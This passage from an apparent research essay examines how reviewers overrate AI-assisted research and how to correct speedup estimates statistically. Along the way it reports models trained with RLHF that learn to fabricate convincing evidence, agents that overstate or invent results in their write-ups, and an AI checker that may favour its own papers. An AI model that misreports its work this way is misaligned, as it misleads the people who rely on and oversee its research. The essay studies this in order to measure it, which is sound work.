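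Random error is an unlikely explanation, because most people (71%, 76% or 90%, depending on the setting) made more mistakes on the trained model's outputs. They did not try less hard either. In programming, they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests. The trained models had become better at fabricating evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the few simple tests people tended to try.

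Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems with the training. The code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward model, which scored the outputs during training, was not given the passage at all, so the language model could learn little except how to sound convincing. Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the three settings with the full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They did not repeat the human part of the study.

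We think the human results are still useful because people did accept those wrong answers more often. They show that reviewers' error rates can differ by about 20 percentage points between two sources of work, even when nobody tells the reviewers which source is which. But they are weak evidence of how large the gap would be for current models, or for models trained with the information they need.

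A more recent experiment varied the explanation instead of the training. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recruited high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult science and mathematics problems. Half the answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below are calculated from the paper's reported accuracy and recall.

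| What people saw with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer is correct | 75% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Suppose the two arms of a trial produced the same number of results, and half the results in each arm were correct, but only the AI-assisted results came with a persuasive write-up. If reviewers behaved like these participants, they would accept 66% of the results with AI and 57% of those without it. The measured speedup would be 1.15, when the true value is 1.

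Giving people arguments on both sides seems to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. But with roughly 100 wrong answers per group, even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be chance. By design, the participants also lacked the expertise to solve most of the problems themselves, so they are poor stand-ins for alignment researchers on familiar topics, but perhaps reasonable ones for reviewers who can't check the work.

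Expert reviewers can miss mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, and some of the ratings contained planted errors. The experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. Counting the ratings they did not object to as accepted gives a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.44.

These experiments show that reviewers can miss many errors and that presentation may affect how many they miss. But none of them compares AI-assisted work with unassisted work, so they don't provide the pair of error rates that the correction needs, and we can't use them to estimate how much more often experts accept invalid research when AI has helped to produce it.

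### Work that reviewers believe is AI-written

In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents without being told their source. Half were proposals by AI models, and half were machine learning papers from 2026. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI proposals averaged 39 overall and the papers averaged 49. The gap was 4 points for presentation and 20 for expected success.

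Reviewers here did not favour the AI proposals overall, but they may still have overrated them. Nobody carried out the proposals to check. The comparison was also uneven, because the human ideas had all led to finished papers.

Although the source was hidden, reviewers labelled the AI proposals as AI-written in 86% of reviews and the human papers as AI-written in 39%. Some of the low ratings could therefore reflect prejudice against AI. However, the 16 proposals by one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored higher than the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, even though reviewers labelled them as AI-written in 88% of reviews.

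A cleaner test is to attach different statements about AI use to the same paper. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* does this with AI systems as reviewers. It reports no evidence of a penalty when the statement says AI only assisted, but raises more concern about papers that disclose work by AI agents. Human reviewers may react differently. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites a finding by BaHammam (2025) that disclosing AI use lowers a manuscript's perceived quality by 0.32 points.

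Such a penalty would lower the measured speedup, while persuasive writing would raise it. Both effects could occur in the same trial, and the evidence does not show which would be larger.

Knowing who wrote a draft can also change how people edit it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), participants edited abstracts written by AI or by people, and only some participants knew which. Reviewers later accepted 77% of the AI-written abstracts whose editors knew the source, and 71% of those whose editors did not. The difference could be chance (p = 0.081), but people may edit more carefully when they know a text came from AI. Researchers in a speedup trial always know whether they used AI, so any extra care they take is part of AI's real effect, and a correction for overrating should not remove it.

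### What blinding, rewriting and discussion can remove

Blinding doesn't help reviewers catch errors that are hard to spot, and as IdeaTaste shows, it may not hide the source well. A trial should therefore ask reviewers to guess the source of each report, as Zhong and colleagues did. If reviewers guess well, comparing their ratings of the same report under different source labels would show how much their beliefs about the source affect their ratings.

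The wording of the rating scale can undermine blinding too. TASTE defined its lowest score as a typical idea from a language model, although its instructions also told researchers not to simply pick out text that sounded AI-written. That definition is harmless when AI wrote everything, but in a trial with two arms it would give reviewers a reason to mark down any report they recognised as AI-assisted.

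Rewriting all the reports in one style should make the source harder to recognise and remove some of the advantage of fluent prose. Baig and colleagues tried this in a side experiment, in which researchers chose between AI proposals and paraphrased human ones of similar style and length. Each kind won about half the time. This doesn't show that the proposals were equally good, because the researchers also agreed with each other only about half the time, and random choices would produce an even split whatever the quality. The researchers also could not distinguish the main set of AI proposals from ones that the same model wrote without the elaborate prompting and selection. Baig and colleagues attribute these results mostly to noise, and note that the style constraints may have favoured AI by limiting which ideas would fit.

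Experts can miss that a research proposal was written by AI when someone has selected and lightly edited it. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first round of a real selection process for safety research projects, after choosing them from 40 candidates and reformatting them. Nobody noticed that AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, but two proposals are far too few to compare AI with people.

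Unlike blinding, rewriting can change the work that reviewers judge, because the editor may correct a confusing argument or remove a telltale inconsistency. If the editor changes only the wording, any flaws that reviewers would have missed before remain in the argument.

Discussion is better suited to correcting mistakes that one reviewer has noticed and another has not, such as a misread method or an overlooked earlier paper, but it takes time. In *TASTE*, researchers spent 90 minutes reading and an hour discussing for every 15 proposals, or about ten minutes per proposal. One reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Reviewing a full research report would take much longer.

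The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested suggest an addition that would take fewer resources. Reviewers could receive the strongest objections to every report in both arms, which might expose flaws that no reviewer would have raised. Without such objections, two reviewers who both find a flawed argument convincing have nothing to disagree about, and discussing it may make them more confident in it.

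## Studies that checked rated research by carrying it out

Reviewers of a research proposal have to predict how its experiments will turn out. Running the experiments for both human and AI proposals shows whether reviewers overrated one group more than the other. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) describes the first large study to do this.

### Carrying out 43 research ideas

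In an earlier study, Si and colleagues collected research ideas from 49 researchers and from an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The ideas were mostly new ways of prompting language models. Expert reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing their source, and gave the AI ideas higher scores on average.

For the new study, 43 researchers each carried out one of these ideas. They named the topics they wanted to work on, and Si and colleagues randomly assigned each a human or AI idea from those topics. Nineteen received a human idea and 24 an AI idea. The researchers had three months, spent 103 hours on average, and submitted their code and a paper of at least four pages. Then 58 experts, who did not know where the ideas came from, wrote 181 reviews of the finished projects.

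The researchers could change the details of the experiments but not the core method. They made about three changes per idea for both human and AI ideas, such as choosing a different dataset or a newer model. Reviewers scored how faithfully each project followed the original idea, and the scores were almost equal (6.5 out of 10 for human ideas and 6.4 for AI ideas). The researchers spent about 19 fewer hours on the AI ideas on average, but the quality of the code was the same, so careless execution is unlikely to explain the change in the ideas' scores.

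| Average score | Human ideas, before → after | Change | AI ideas, before → after | Change | Further fall for AI ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 1.35 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 1.83 |
| Excitement | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 1.84 |
| Novelty | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 1.04 |

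If we treat the later scores as the stronger check, reviewers had overrated the human ideas by 0.63 points overall and the AI ideas by 1.98. The 0.63 points that both groups lost are uniform overrating, and the other 1.35 points that the AI ideas lost are differential overrating. Only differential overrating changes the comparison between the groups. The AI ideas led by 0.79 points before anyone carried the ideas out and trailed by 0.56 afterwards, a change of 1.35.

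The further fall of 1.35 points is better evidence of overrating than the common fall of 0.63 points. Reviewers judged proposals first and papers later, and a score of 5 may not mean the same thing for both. If reviewers hold finished papers to a higher standard, scores would drop in both groups even if nobody had overrated anything. Subtracting one group's fall from the other's removes this effect, as long as it affected both groups equally.

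To score effectiveness, the early reviewers had to predict how well each method would work. On average, their predictions were about right for human ideas but nearly two points too high for AI ideas. The tendency for top-rated options to disappoint, which Smith and Winkler analysed, does not explain this gap, because Si and colleagues assigned the ideas at random instead of picking those with the highest scores.

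### Why the AI ideas lost more

Si and colleagues sorted the reviewers' written comments by subject. Before execution, reviewers often scored a proposal assuming that the method would work. One wrote that an AI-generated idea for reducing social bias would deserve acceptance at any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that their success was hard to predict. After execution, almost all reviewers considered the actual results. They also criticised missing baselines and heavy computing requirements, which reviewers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

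Some AI proposals also included studies that were too expensive to run. One idea, for adapting a model's answers to different cultures, called for ratings by native speakers and cultural experts, and this was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, to save time and money, and a later reviewer listed the lack of human ratings as a weakness. Researchers made the same change to six of the 24 AI ideas and to none of the human ones. When Si and colleagues left those six out, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

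The study therefore supports the explanation that reviewers overrate AI proposals more than human ones because they give AI proposals credit for results and resources that do not yet exist. Human proposals could also receive such credit, but Si and colleagues found that human researchers were better at keeping their experiments feasible.

### How much weight the later scores can bear

The extra fall for AI ideas is statistically significant on all four measures, with a p-value of 0.004 for the overall score. That p-value roughly implies a standard error of a little under half a point, so the extra fall in the overall score is plausibly between about half a point and just over two points.

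It is less clear that the human ideas were better after execution. If each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate observation, the human ideas have a significantly higher overall score than the AI ideas. But each project received four or five reviews, so the reviews are not all independent evidence about human and AI ideas in general. When the reviews are averaged into one score per idea, the sample is 43 ideas and none of the differences is significant (p = 0.175 for the overall score).

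The scores given after execution are also reviewers' judgments. Reviewers spent about 53 minutes on each project and could see the results and code, but they still had to decide how novel or important the work was. If the field shares a mistaken belief about what matters, that belief would inflate the scores both before and after execution, so it would not show up in the difference between them. The effectiveness score is probably the least affected, because it depends most directly on the results.

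Early and late scores were also only weakly correlated in most cases. For AI ideas, the correlation for excitement was moderately negative, so proposals first rated more exciting tended to score somewhat lower later. Subtracting 1.98 points from every AI idea's score would correct the group's average but not identify the good ideas. Noise in both sets of scores also weakens the correlation, so the result doesn't prove that the early reviews were worthless.

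Dropouts add further uncertainty. Si and colleagues recruited 66 researchers, and 23 did not finish. One had received an idea too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If some of them lost interest because their idea was not working, the finished projects would be better than a random sample of the assigned ideas, and the study would underestimate the overrating in whichever group lost more weak ideas.

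### Applying the gap to another trial

The simplest way to use these results is to subtract each group's fall from its ratings. Suppose reviewers in a new trial give AI-assisted proposals an average of 6.0 and unassisted ones 5.5. Subtracting 1.98 from the first average and 0.63 from the second leaves 4.02 and 4.87, so the AI-assisted proposals go from leading by 0.5 to trailing by 0.85.

This corrects a difference between averages, but a speedup is a ratio, and the ratio of two average scores on a 1-to-10 scale is not meaningful because it depends on where the scale starts. In the execution study, the AI ideas' average overall score was 1.17 times the human average before execution and 0.86 times afterwards. On a 0-to-9 scale, the same judgements would have given 1.22 and 0.81. A constant correction can also produce impossible values, since subtracting almost two points from a rating of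 2 gives a score below the scale's minimum of 1.

A better approach is to choose a minimum score for counting an idea as valid, then find the share of ideas in each arm that reach it before and after execution. This gives the number of accepted ideas per valid one, which distorts the measured speedup. Anyone could try this with the data Si and colleagues have released, but shares based on 19 and 24 ideas would be very imprecise.

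Even a precise version of this correction could fail in a new setting. In the example trial, overrating multiplies the estimated speedup by 1.71. That factor could be different in a second trial with the same hours, numbers of reports and reviewer accuracy, but in a field where valid results are more common.

| | Example trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Valid share without AI | 40% | 60% |
| Valid share with AI | 25% | 50% |
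| Reports accepted without AI | 42 | 58 |
| Reports accepted with AI | 90 | 120 |
| Measured speedup | 2.14 | 2.07 |
| True speedup | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Measured speedup divided by 1.71 | 1.25 | 1.21 |

The borrowed correction gives a speedup of 1.21 when the true speedup is 1.67. The right factor for the second trial is 1.24, because reviewers have less invalid work to accept by mistake. Their sensitivity and specificity are the same in both trials, so those rates could have been reused even though the factor could not. An execution study is therefore more useful if it reports reviewers' error rates for each arm as well as the fall in the average score.

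The stage at which reviewers judge the work matters even more, because the 1.35 points are the difference between judging a proposal and judging a finished project. Reviewers who read full reports have already seen the experimental results, so subtracting 1.35 points would correct for an error they could not have made. The figure is more relevant to trials that stop at the proposal, as TASTE did. For full reports, we would need the gap between a review of the report and a later attempt to replicate it, which Si and colleagues did not measure.

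The ideas also came from a model that is now old. Newer models may propose more realistic experiments, but their ideas still differ from human ones as a group. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) gave nine newer models the titles and abstracts of earlier work that had probably inspired each of 11,683 published papers, then had the models propose their own ideas. Depending on the model, 47% to 64% of these ideas started from a need to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12% of the human ideas.

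Nobody carried out the models' ideas, so the comparison can't show whether reviewers would overrate them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ideas identified problems about as precisely as the published papers did, scoring 2.60 to the papers' 2.56 on a scale from 0 to 3, according to the AI model that classified them. But the models' ideas covered a narrow range, so an error in how reviewers rate one kind of idea could affect their average rating more than the human ideas'. For example, if reviewers rated ideas that connect separate lines of research two points too high, and all others correctly, they would overrate the human ideas by 0.24 points on average and the AI ideas by 0.94 to 1.28.

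Only six of the 43 projects concerned safety, two from human ideas and four from AI ideas. Si and colleagues include three of the six in a random selection of examples. The human idea, a way to make a system behave as if it had forgotten certain information, scored 5.3 overall after execution. The two AI ideas, both for making models more robust, scored 4.8 and 4.5. All three beat the average for their group, but three projects are too few to tell whether the gap is smaller for safety research. A researcher can test these prompting methods within three months, but not whether a much larger model will conceal its aims.

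Finally, the study measured the quality of ideas but not the hours it took to produce them. Generating ideas faster can save little time when each one takes about a hundred hours to carry out. Suppose a researcher needs 10 hours to develop an idea and 100 hours to carry it out. If AI supplies ideas instantly, the researcher completes 10% more projects per hour. If 40% of the projects based on human ideas are valid, AI produces a speedup only if at least 37% of the projects based on its ideas are valid.

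### Research that AI agents carried out themselves

In the execution study, people did all the experimental work. Two studies from 2026 instead gave AI agents a research question and checked what the agents produced.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether agents could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method, self-distillation policy optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, which had not seen this method, ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Epoch AI compared the improvement from their best methods with that from the human one.

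In the full report, Owen (2026) states that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models did better without fully matching the human method, but they already knew about the method from their training.

This is a strict outcome check, because the trained model's performance does not depend on how convincing the write-up is. It gives a direct reason to distrust ratings based on write-ups alone. However, an overstated result inflates a measured speedup only if reviewers believe it, so the 15% cannot be used as a reviewer error rate. The comparison is also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a human method that had already succeeded, and other human researchers' failed attempts are not counted.

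Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research questions whose answers can't be judged by a single score. They asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers for their main research questions, gave each question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and had the same researchers review the resulting paper. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in credits for calling the model, and separate funds for experiments.

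The original authors rejected both papers, giving the one on personas a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). Both agents had started with hypotheses that the original authors found reasonable and similar to their own first approaches, but abandoned them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The second agent tried six ways of using the model's internal signals. None worked, and it argued that such signals offered no advantage. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this inference "a huge leap".

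Rerunning the experiments would not have exposed that flaw. Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and code and found no sign that the final papers hid or misrepresented results. The agents also supplied code to reproduce every number. Someone who checked only whether the results replicated might therefore have accepted both papers, although their conclusions did not follow from the evidence. An outcome check on alignment research has to cover the conclusion as well as the experiment, and checking the conclusion usually requires another expert judgement.

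The agents also had access to AI reviewers, so ordinary AI reviews can be compared with those of experts who had spent months on the same question. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance, but it mostly returned "weak reject", which was milder than the experts' verdict. An outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its reviews too much weight. The AI reviewers identified many of the problems that the experts considered decisive, such as the hand-picked data, but listed them alongside minor ones.

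Because both papers were bad, this comparison provides some evidence about the reviewers' specificity but none about their sensitivity. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a tool that rejects everything would have done just as well on these two papers. The sample is also too small to estimate how often agents succeed. Even if 75% of such papers were good enough for acceptance, two rejections would happen about 6% of the time.

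The experts' verdicts could be too harsh. They knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred the approach they had taken themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in the debate about AI automating its own development, which could have influenced the research. They want the core team for future evaluations to include people who disagree with them. A second run on the tabular-data question, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, reproduced most of the failures, which makes it less likely that one model or tool caused them.

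The two studies also differ in how honestly their agents reported results. Epoch AI's agents overstated their results and those of Kirgis and colleagues did not, which may be partly because of supervision. In the runs by Kirgis and colleagues, subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and the main agent, which was told to double-check their work, caught all five.

A larger test at Carnegie Mellon University, described in a news brief by Inc. Russia, suggests that AI systems often misreport their research. Nine systems each worked on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check for scientific integrity, most often because they described steps the system had not carried out. Others gave figures that contradicted the system's logs.

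GPT-6 Astra, an AI model that was also one of the nine systems, did the checking. Eleven of its 15 papers passed, more than for any other system, so it may have favoured its own work. Human scientists agreed with its judgements of scientific quality about two-thirds of the time. The 84% failure rate is therefore uncertain. However, comparing a report with the logs takes little work and can find invented steps without repeating the experiment. A speedup trial could do this for every AI-assisted report.

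None of these agent studies had people do comparable work without AI under the same conditions, so they cannot show whether reviewers overrate AI work and human work by the same amount or by different amounts. They also had no researcher reading and correcting the AI's output before it was submitted, as a speedup trial would. Neither these studies nor the execution study can show how much overrating would remain after such correction, which depends on how carefully researchers check.

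### The cost of carrying out the work

Execution studies are rare because they are expensive. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, or roughly $2,650 per project before the cost of computing and reviews. Carrying out all 300 reports in the example trial, at 103 hours each, would take about 31,000 hours. That is more than fifteen times as long as the trial, so a trial would have to check a random subset.

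AI agents could make such checks cheaper. Both agents in the main runs by Kirgis and colleagues handled the engineering almost entirely without help and spent less than half of their $3,000 credits. But they gave up on promising hypotheses after small tests. An agent that did this while checking a trial would record some valid ideas as failures. These errors would bias the corrected speedup if they were more common in one arm of the trial. Researchers could check for them by mixing in ideas that people have already shown to work in unpublished papers, and counting how many the agent rejects.

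## Correcting ratings with a checked sample

Organisers who can't check every report can correct all the ratings by checking a small sample. Reviewers first rate every report in both arms. The organisers then draw a random sample from each arm, and a separate team runs outcome checks on it without seeing the reviewers' decisions or knowing which reports had AI help. Comparing the checks with the ratings shows how often reviewers were wrong in each arm, and so roughly how many of the unchecked reports are valid.

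Reviewers should finish rating the reports before anyone draws the sample. If they knew which reports the checkers would test, they might read those more carefully, and their error rates on the sample would understate their error rates on the other reports.

### Estimating and removing the error

Suppose the checkers test 50 of the 100 unassisted reports in the example trial and 80 of the 200 AI-assisted ones. If each sample happens to be exactly representative of its arm, the results are as follows.

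| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reports checked | 50 | 80 |
| Valid, and reviewers accepted | 18 | 18 |
| Valid, but reviewers rejected | 2 | 2 |
| Invalid, but reviewers accepted | 3 | 18 |
| Invalid, and reviewers rejected | 27 | 42 |

Sensitivity is 18/20, or 0.9, in both arms. Specificity is 27/30, or 0.9, without AI and 42/60, or 0.7, with it. The valid share p then follows from rearranging the formula for the accepted share:

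p = (accepted share + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

Lee and colleagues use this formula to correct for AI judges' errors, and credit it to Rogan and Gladen's 1978 paper on medical screening. In the AI arm, reviewers accepted 45% of the reports, so p = (0.45 + 0.7 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.25, which gives 50 valid reports. In the other arm, they accepted 42%, so p = (0.42 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.9 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.40, which gives 40 valid reports. The corrected speedup is 50/40 = 1.25, which is the true value.

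A real sample will not mirror its arm exactly, so the estimated error rates will be somewhat off. If the checked sample contains m₁ valid and m₀ invalid reports, the variance of the corrected share is roughly

[(1 − p)² · Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p² · Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)².

Lee and colleagues' version has another term for uncertainty in the accepted share, which drops out here because reviewers rated every report in the trial. The variance also shrinks in proportion as fewer reports remain unchecked, since checked reports need no estimate of their validity.

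For the samples above, this gives a standard error of 6.1 percentage points for the AI arm's estimate of 25% and 3.8 points for the other arm's 40%. As fractions of the estimates, these are 0.245 and 0.094. The speedup is a ratio, so its relative standard error is about √(0.245² + 0.094²) = 0.26. Dividing and multiplying the estimated speedup of 1.25 by e^(1.96 × 0.26) gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.75 to 2.09.

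After 130 checks, the organisers can just about rule out the uncorrected 2.14, but they can't tell whether AI made the researchers faster or slower. The interval covers only the error from checking a sample. A prediction of the speedup for other researchers would also have to include the variation between people and tasks, which more checks can't reduce.

If reviewers accept all 20 valid reports in a sample, their sensitivity is probably high, but the sample is too small to enter it as exactly 1 with no uncertainty. To avoid this, Lee and colleagues add one correct and one incorrect decision to each count before they calculate the interval. Reports by the same researcher may also share faults, in which case 80 reports contain less information than 80 independent ones.

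### Why each arm needs its own error rates

Checking reports in only one arm and using the same error rates for both would take less work, but it wouldn't improve the estimate. If the organisers apply the unassisted arm's specificity of 0.9 to the AI arm, they get p = (0.45 + 0.9 − 1)/0.8 = 43.75%, or 87.5 valid reports. The speedup is then 2.19, compared with 2.14 uncorrected. Pooling all 300 reports gives an average specificity of 0.757, which is too high for the AI arm and too low for the other. The resulting speedup of 2.34 is even worse.

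Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem in real data. Two small language models answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers, and AI judges marked the answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. One judge, Mistral Large, could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better on Qwen's. When the correction used the same error rates for both models, it put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). With separate rates for each model, the estimated difference was close to zero, but the interval ran from −64 to +53 points.

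The failure is so large because the formula divides by Se + Sp − 1, a measure of how well the judge separates valid from invalid work. In the example trial, this measure is 0.8 without AI and 0.6 with AI. For Gemma's biology answers it was about 0.09, so the division multiplied any mistake in the error rates roughly elevenfold.

Using the same error rates for both arms is unsafe even when a test finds no significant difference between the arms' rates. On mathematics questions, Fiedler found no significant difference in how well Mistral Large judged the two models. The models had almost exactly the same accuracy, but the shared correction put Gemma behind by 3 to 16 points.

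A speedup trial is also likely to miss real differences in false-acceptance rates between arms. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) calculates that detecting a 10-point gap takes about 292 invalid items in each arm. By the same kind of calculation, detecting the 20-point gap in the example trial takes about 62 per arm, but the unassisted arm contains only 60 invalid reports in total. Organisers should therefore use a separate error rate for each arm even when the observed rates look similar.

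Crayton's own data show how imprecise separate rates can be. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists, then received either a neutral follow-up prompt or one insisting that the thing existed. The insistent prompt raised the rate of unsupported claims by 11.3 points according to an automatic scorer, and by 7.0 points according to the reference labels, which came from another AI model. Crayton corrected the scorer's figure with 48 checked responses per arm and got 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7. The correction overshot the reference figure, and the interval was too wide to be useful.

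### Checking only the accepted reports

The organisers could instead check only the accepted reports and discard the invalid ones. This gives the right speedup if reviewers have the same sensitivity in both arms. In the example trial, it leaves 45 of the 90 accepted AI-assisted reports and 36 of the 42 accepted unassisted ones, for a ratio of 1.25.

This shortcut needs far fewer checks than the full correction. Checking a random 45 of the accepted AI-assisted reports and 15 of the accepted unassisted ones would give an interval of about 0.96 to 1.63, narrower than the interval from the 130 checks above.

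However, unequal sensitivities multiply the estimated speedup by the ratio of sensitivity with AI to sensitivity without it. If reviewers are prejudiced against AI and accept only 60% of its valid reports, 30 valid AI-assisted reports remain and the speedup appears to be 0.83. Persuasive writing has the opposite effect. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, a one-sided argument raised acceptance of correct answers from 61% to 75%. A similar difference between the arms would make a speedup of 1.25 appear to be 1.54.

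Testing whether the sensitivities are equal is difficult because so few rejected reports are valid. In the example trial, only 5 of the 110 rejected AI-assisted reports are valid, so someone who checks 20 of them has a better than one-in-three chance of finding none. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes the same difficulty with labels that an AI model assigns to texts, where a sample of flagged items quickly reveals false positives but missed items are a few percent of a much larger group.

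A compromise is to check both groups but concentrate on the accepted reports, then weight the results by the size of each group. In the AI arm, checking about two accepted reports for every rejected one gives the most precise estimate, because half of the accepted reports are valid, while almost all of the rejected ones are invalid. In the unassisted arm, an even split is best.

The exact split of checks between groups matters less than giving the large groups enough of them. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) simulated audits of a model's answers in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, with the answers grouped by how confident the model was. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.6 percentage points when every group received the same number of checks and 2.5 points when the checks were proportional to group size. The theoretically best split lowered the error only slightly further.

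### Numerical ratings and prediction-powered inference

In many trials, reviewers give a score instead of a yes or no. The ratio of these scores can serve as a speedup only if the scale has a meaningful zero.

A method called *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) corrects the average score by the average error in the checked sample:

corrected average = (1/N) Σ Rᵢ + (1/n) Σ (Vᵢ − Rᵢ).

Here Rᵢ is a report's rating and Vᵢ is its value according to the outcome check. The first sum covers all N reports in the arm, and the second covers the n checked ones. Suppose the AI-assisted reports in the example trial have an average rating of 4.5, and the checked reports' values average 2.0 points below their ratings. The corrected average is 2.5. If the unassisted reports have an average rating of 4.2 and the checked reports' values average 0.2 points below their ratings, the corrected average is 4.0.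 The total value is 200 × 2.5 = 500 with AI and 100 × 4.0 = 400 without, so the speedup is 500/400 = 1.25.

PPI got its name in 2023, but Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that its formula is identical to one that survey statisticians published in 1976. They normally estimate separately within each group, while explanations of PPI usually present a single correction for the whole sample. Mozer proves that this single correction cancels when we subtract one arm's average from the other's, so all of the differential error remains, however many items people check.

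A pooled correction changes a ratio but does not necessarily make it more accurate. With equal numbers of checks in each arm, it would lower both averages in the example by 1.1 points, to 3.4 and 3.1, giving a speedup of 2.19.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the ratings count:

corrected average = V̄ + λ(R̄ − R̄ₛ),

where V̄ is the average checked value, R̄ is the average rating of all reports, and R̄ₛ is the average rating of the checked ones. If the checked AI-assisted reports have an average rating of 4.8, against 4.5 for the whole arm, the sample probably contains slightly better reports than usual. The estimate should then be a little lower than V̄, and λ sets how much lower. At λ = 0 the ratings have no effect, and at λ = 1 the formula is the original PPI. In a large trial, the most precise choice is the covariance of ratings and checked values divided by the variance of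 the ratings.

PPI++ also works for accept-or-reject decisions, if we count an accepted or valid report as 1 and any other as 0. The best λ in the example trial is about 0.45 with AI and 0.79 without it, since reviewers judge the unassisted reports more accurately. The table below compares approximate 95% intervals around the true speedup of 1.25. "Checks alone" means ignoring the reviewers' decisions and using the valid share of the random sample.

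| Checks without AI + with AI | Checks alone | PPI++ | Misclassification formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 + 40 | 0.66–2.36 | 0.77–2.02 | 0.54–2.91 |
| 50 + 80 | 0.86–1.83 | 0.94–1.67 | 0.75–2.09 |
| 75 + 120 | 0.98–1.59 | 1.04–1.51 | 0.89–1.75 |

With a random sample from each arm, the misclassification formula does worse in this example than ignoring the reviewers. Choi and colleagues found a similar result when they had eight AI models judge each other's answers and compared the formula with checking a random sample of answers alone. Even under favourable assumptions, the formula needed fewer human checks for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, and for none on a benchmark with images. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but applying the formula to its judgements took four times as many human checks as using a random sample alone.

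The misclassification formula is more useful when the checked reports are not a random sample of the trial. Lee and colleagues simulated a case in which half the answers under evaluation were correct, while the correct share of the checked answers ranged from 25% to 75%. The formula remained unbiased, but PPI did not. Organisers could therefore apply the formula using checks from an earlier trial with a different share of valid work, provided that reviewers' sensitivity and specificity in each arm had stayed the same.

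### Tests on AI judges

Most tests of these corrections use an AI model as the judge and people as the reference. In their main simulation, Lee and colleagues gave the judge a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the same as the reviewers of AI-assisted work in the example trial. They did 10,000 runs at each of 21 levels of true accuracy, each with 1,000 items to evaluate and 200 checked ones. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time. Intervals from the uncorrected scores almost never did, except at a few levels where the judge's two kinds of error canceled out.

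They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two AI responses is better. GPT-4.1-mini acted as the judge, and 10% of the human votes served as checks. For each of six models, the interval contained the true win rate in 95 to 99 of 100 random splits. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would be too wide for most comparisons between arms.

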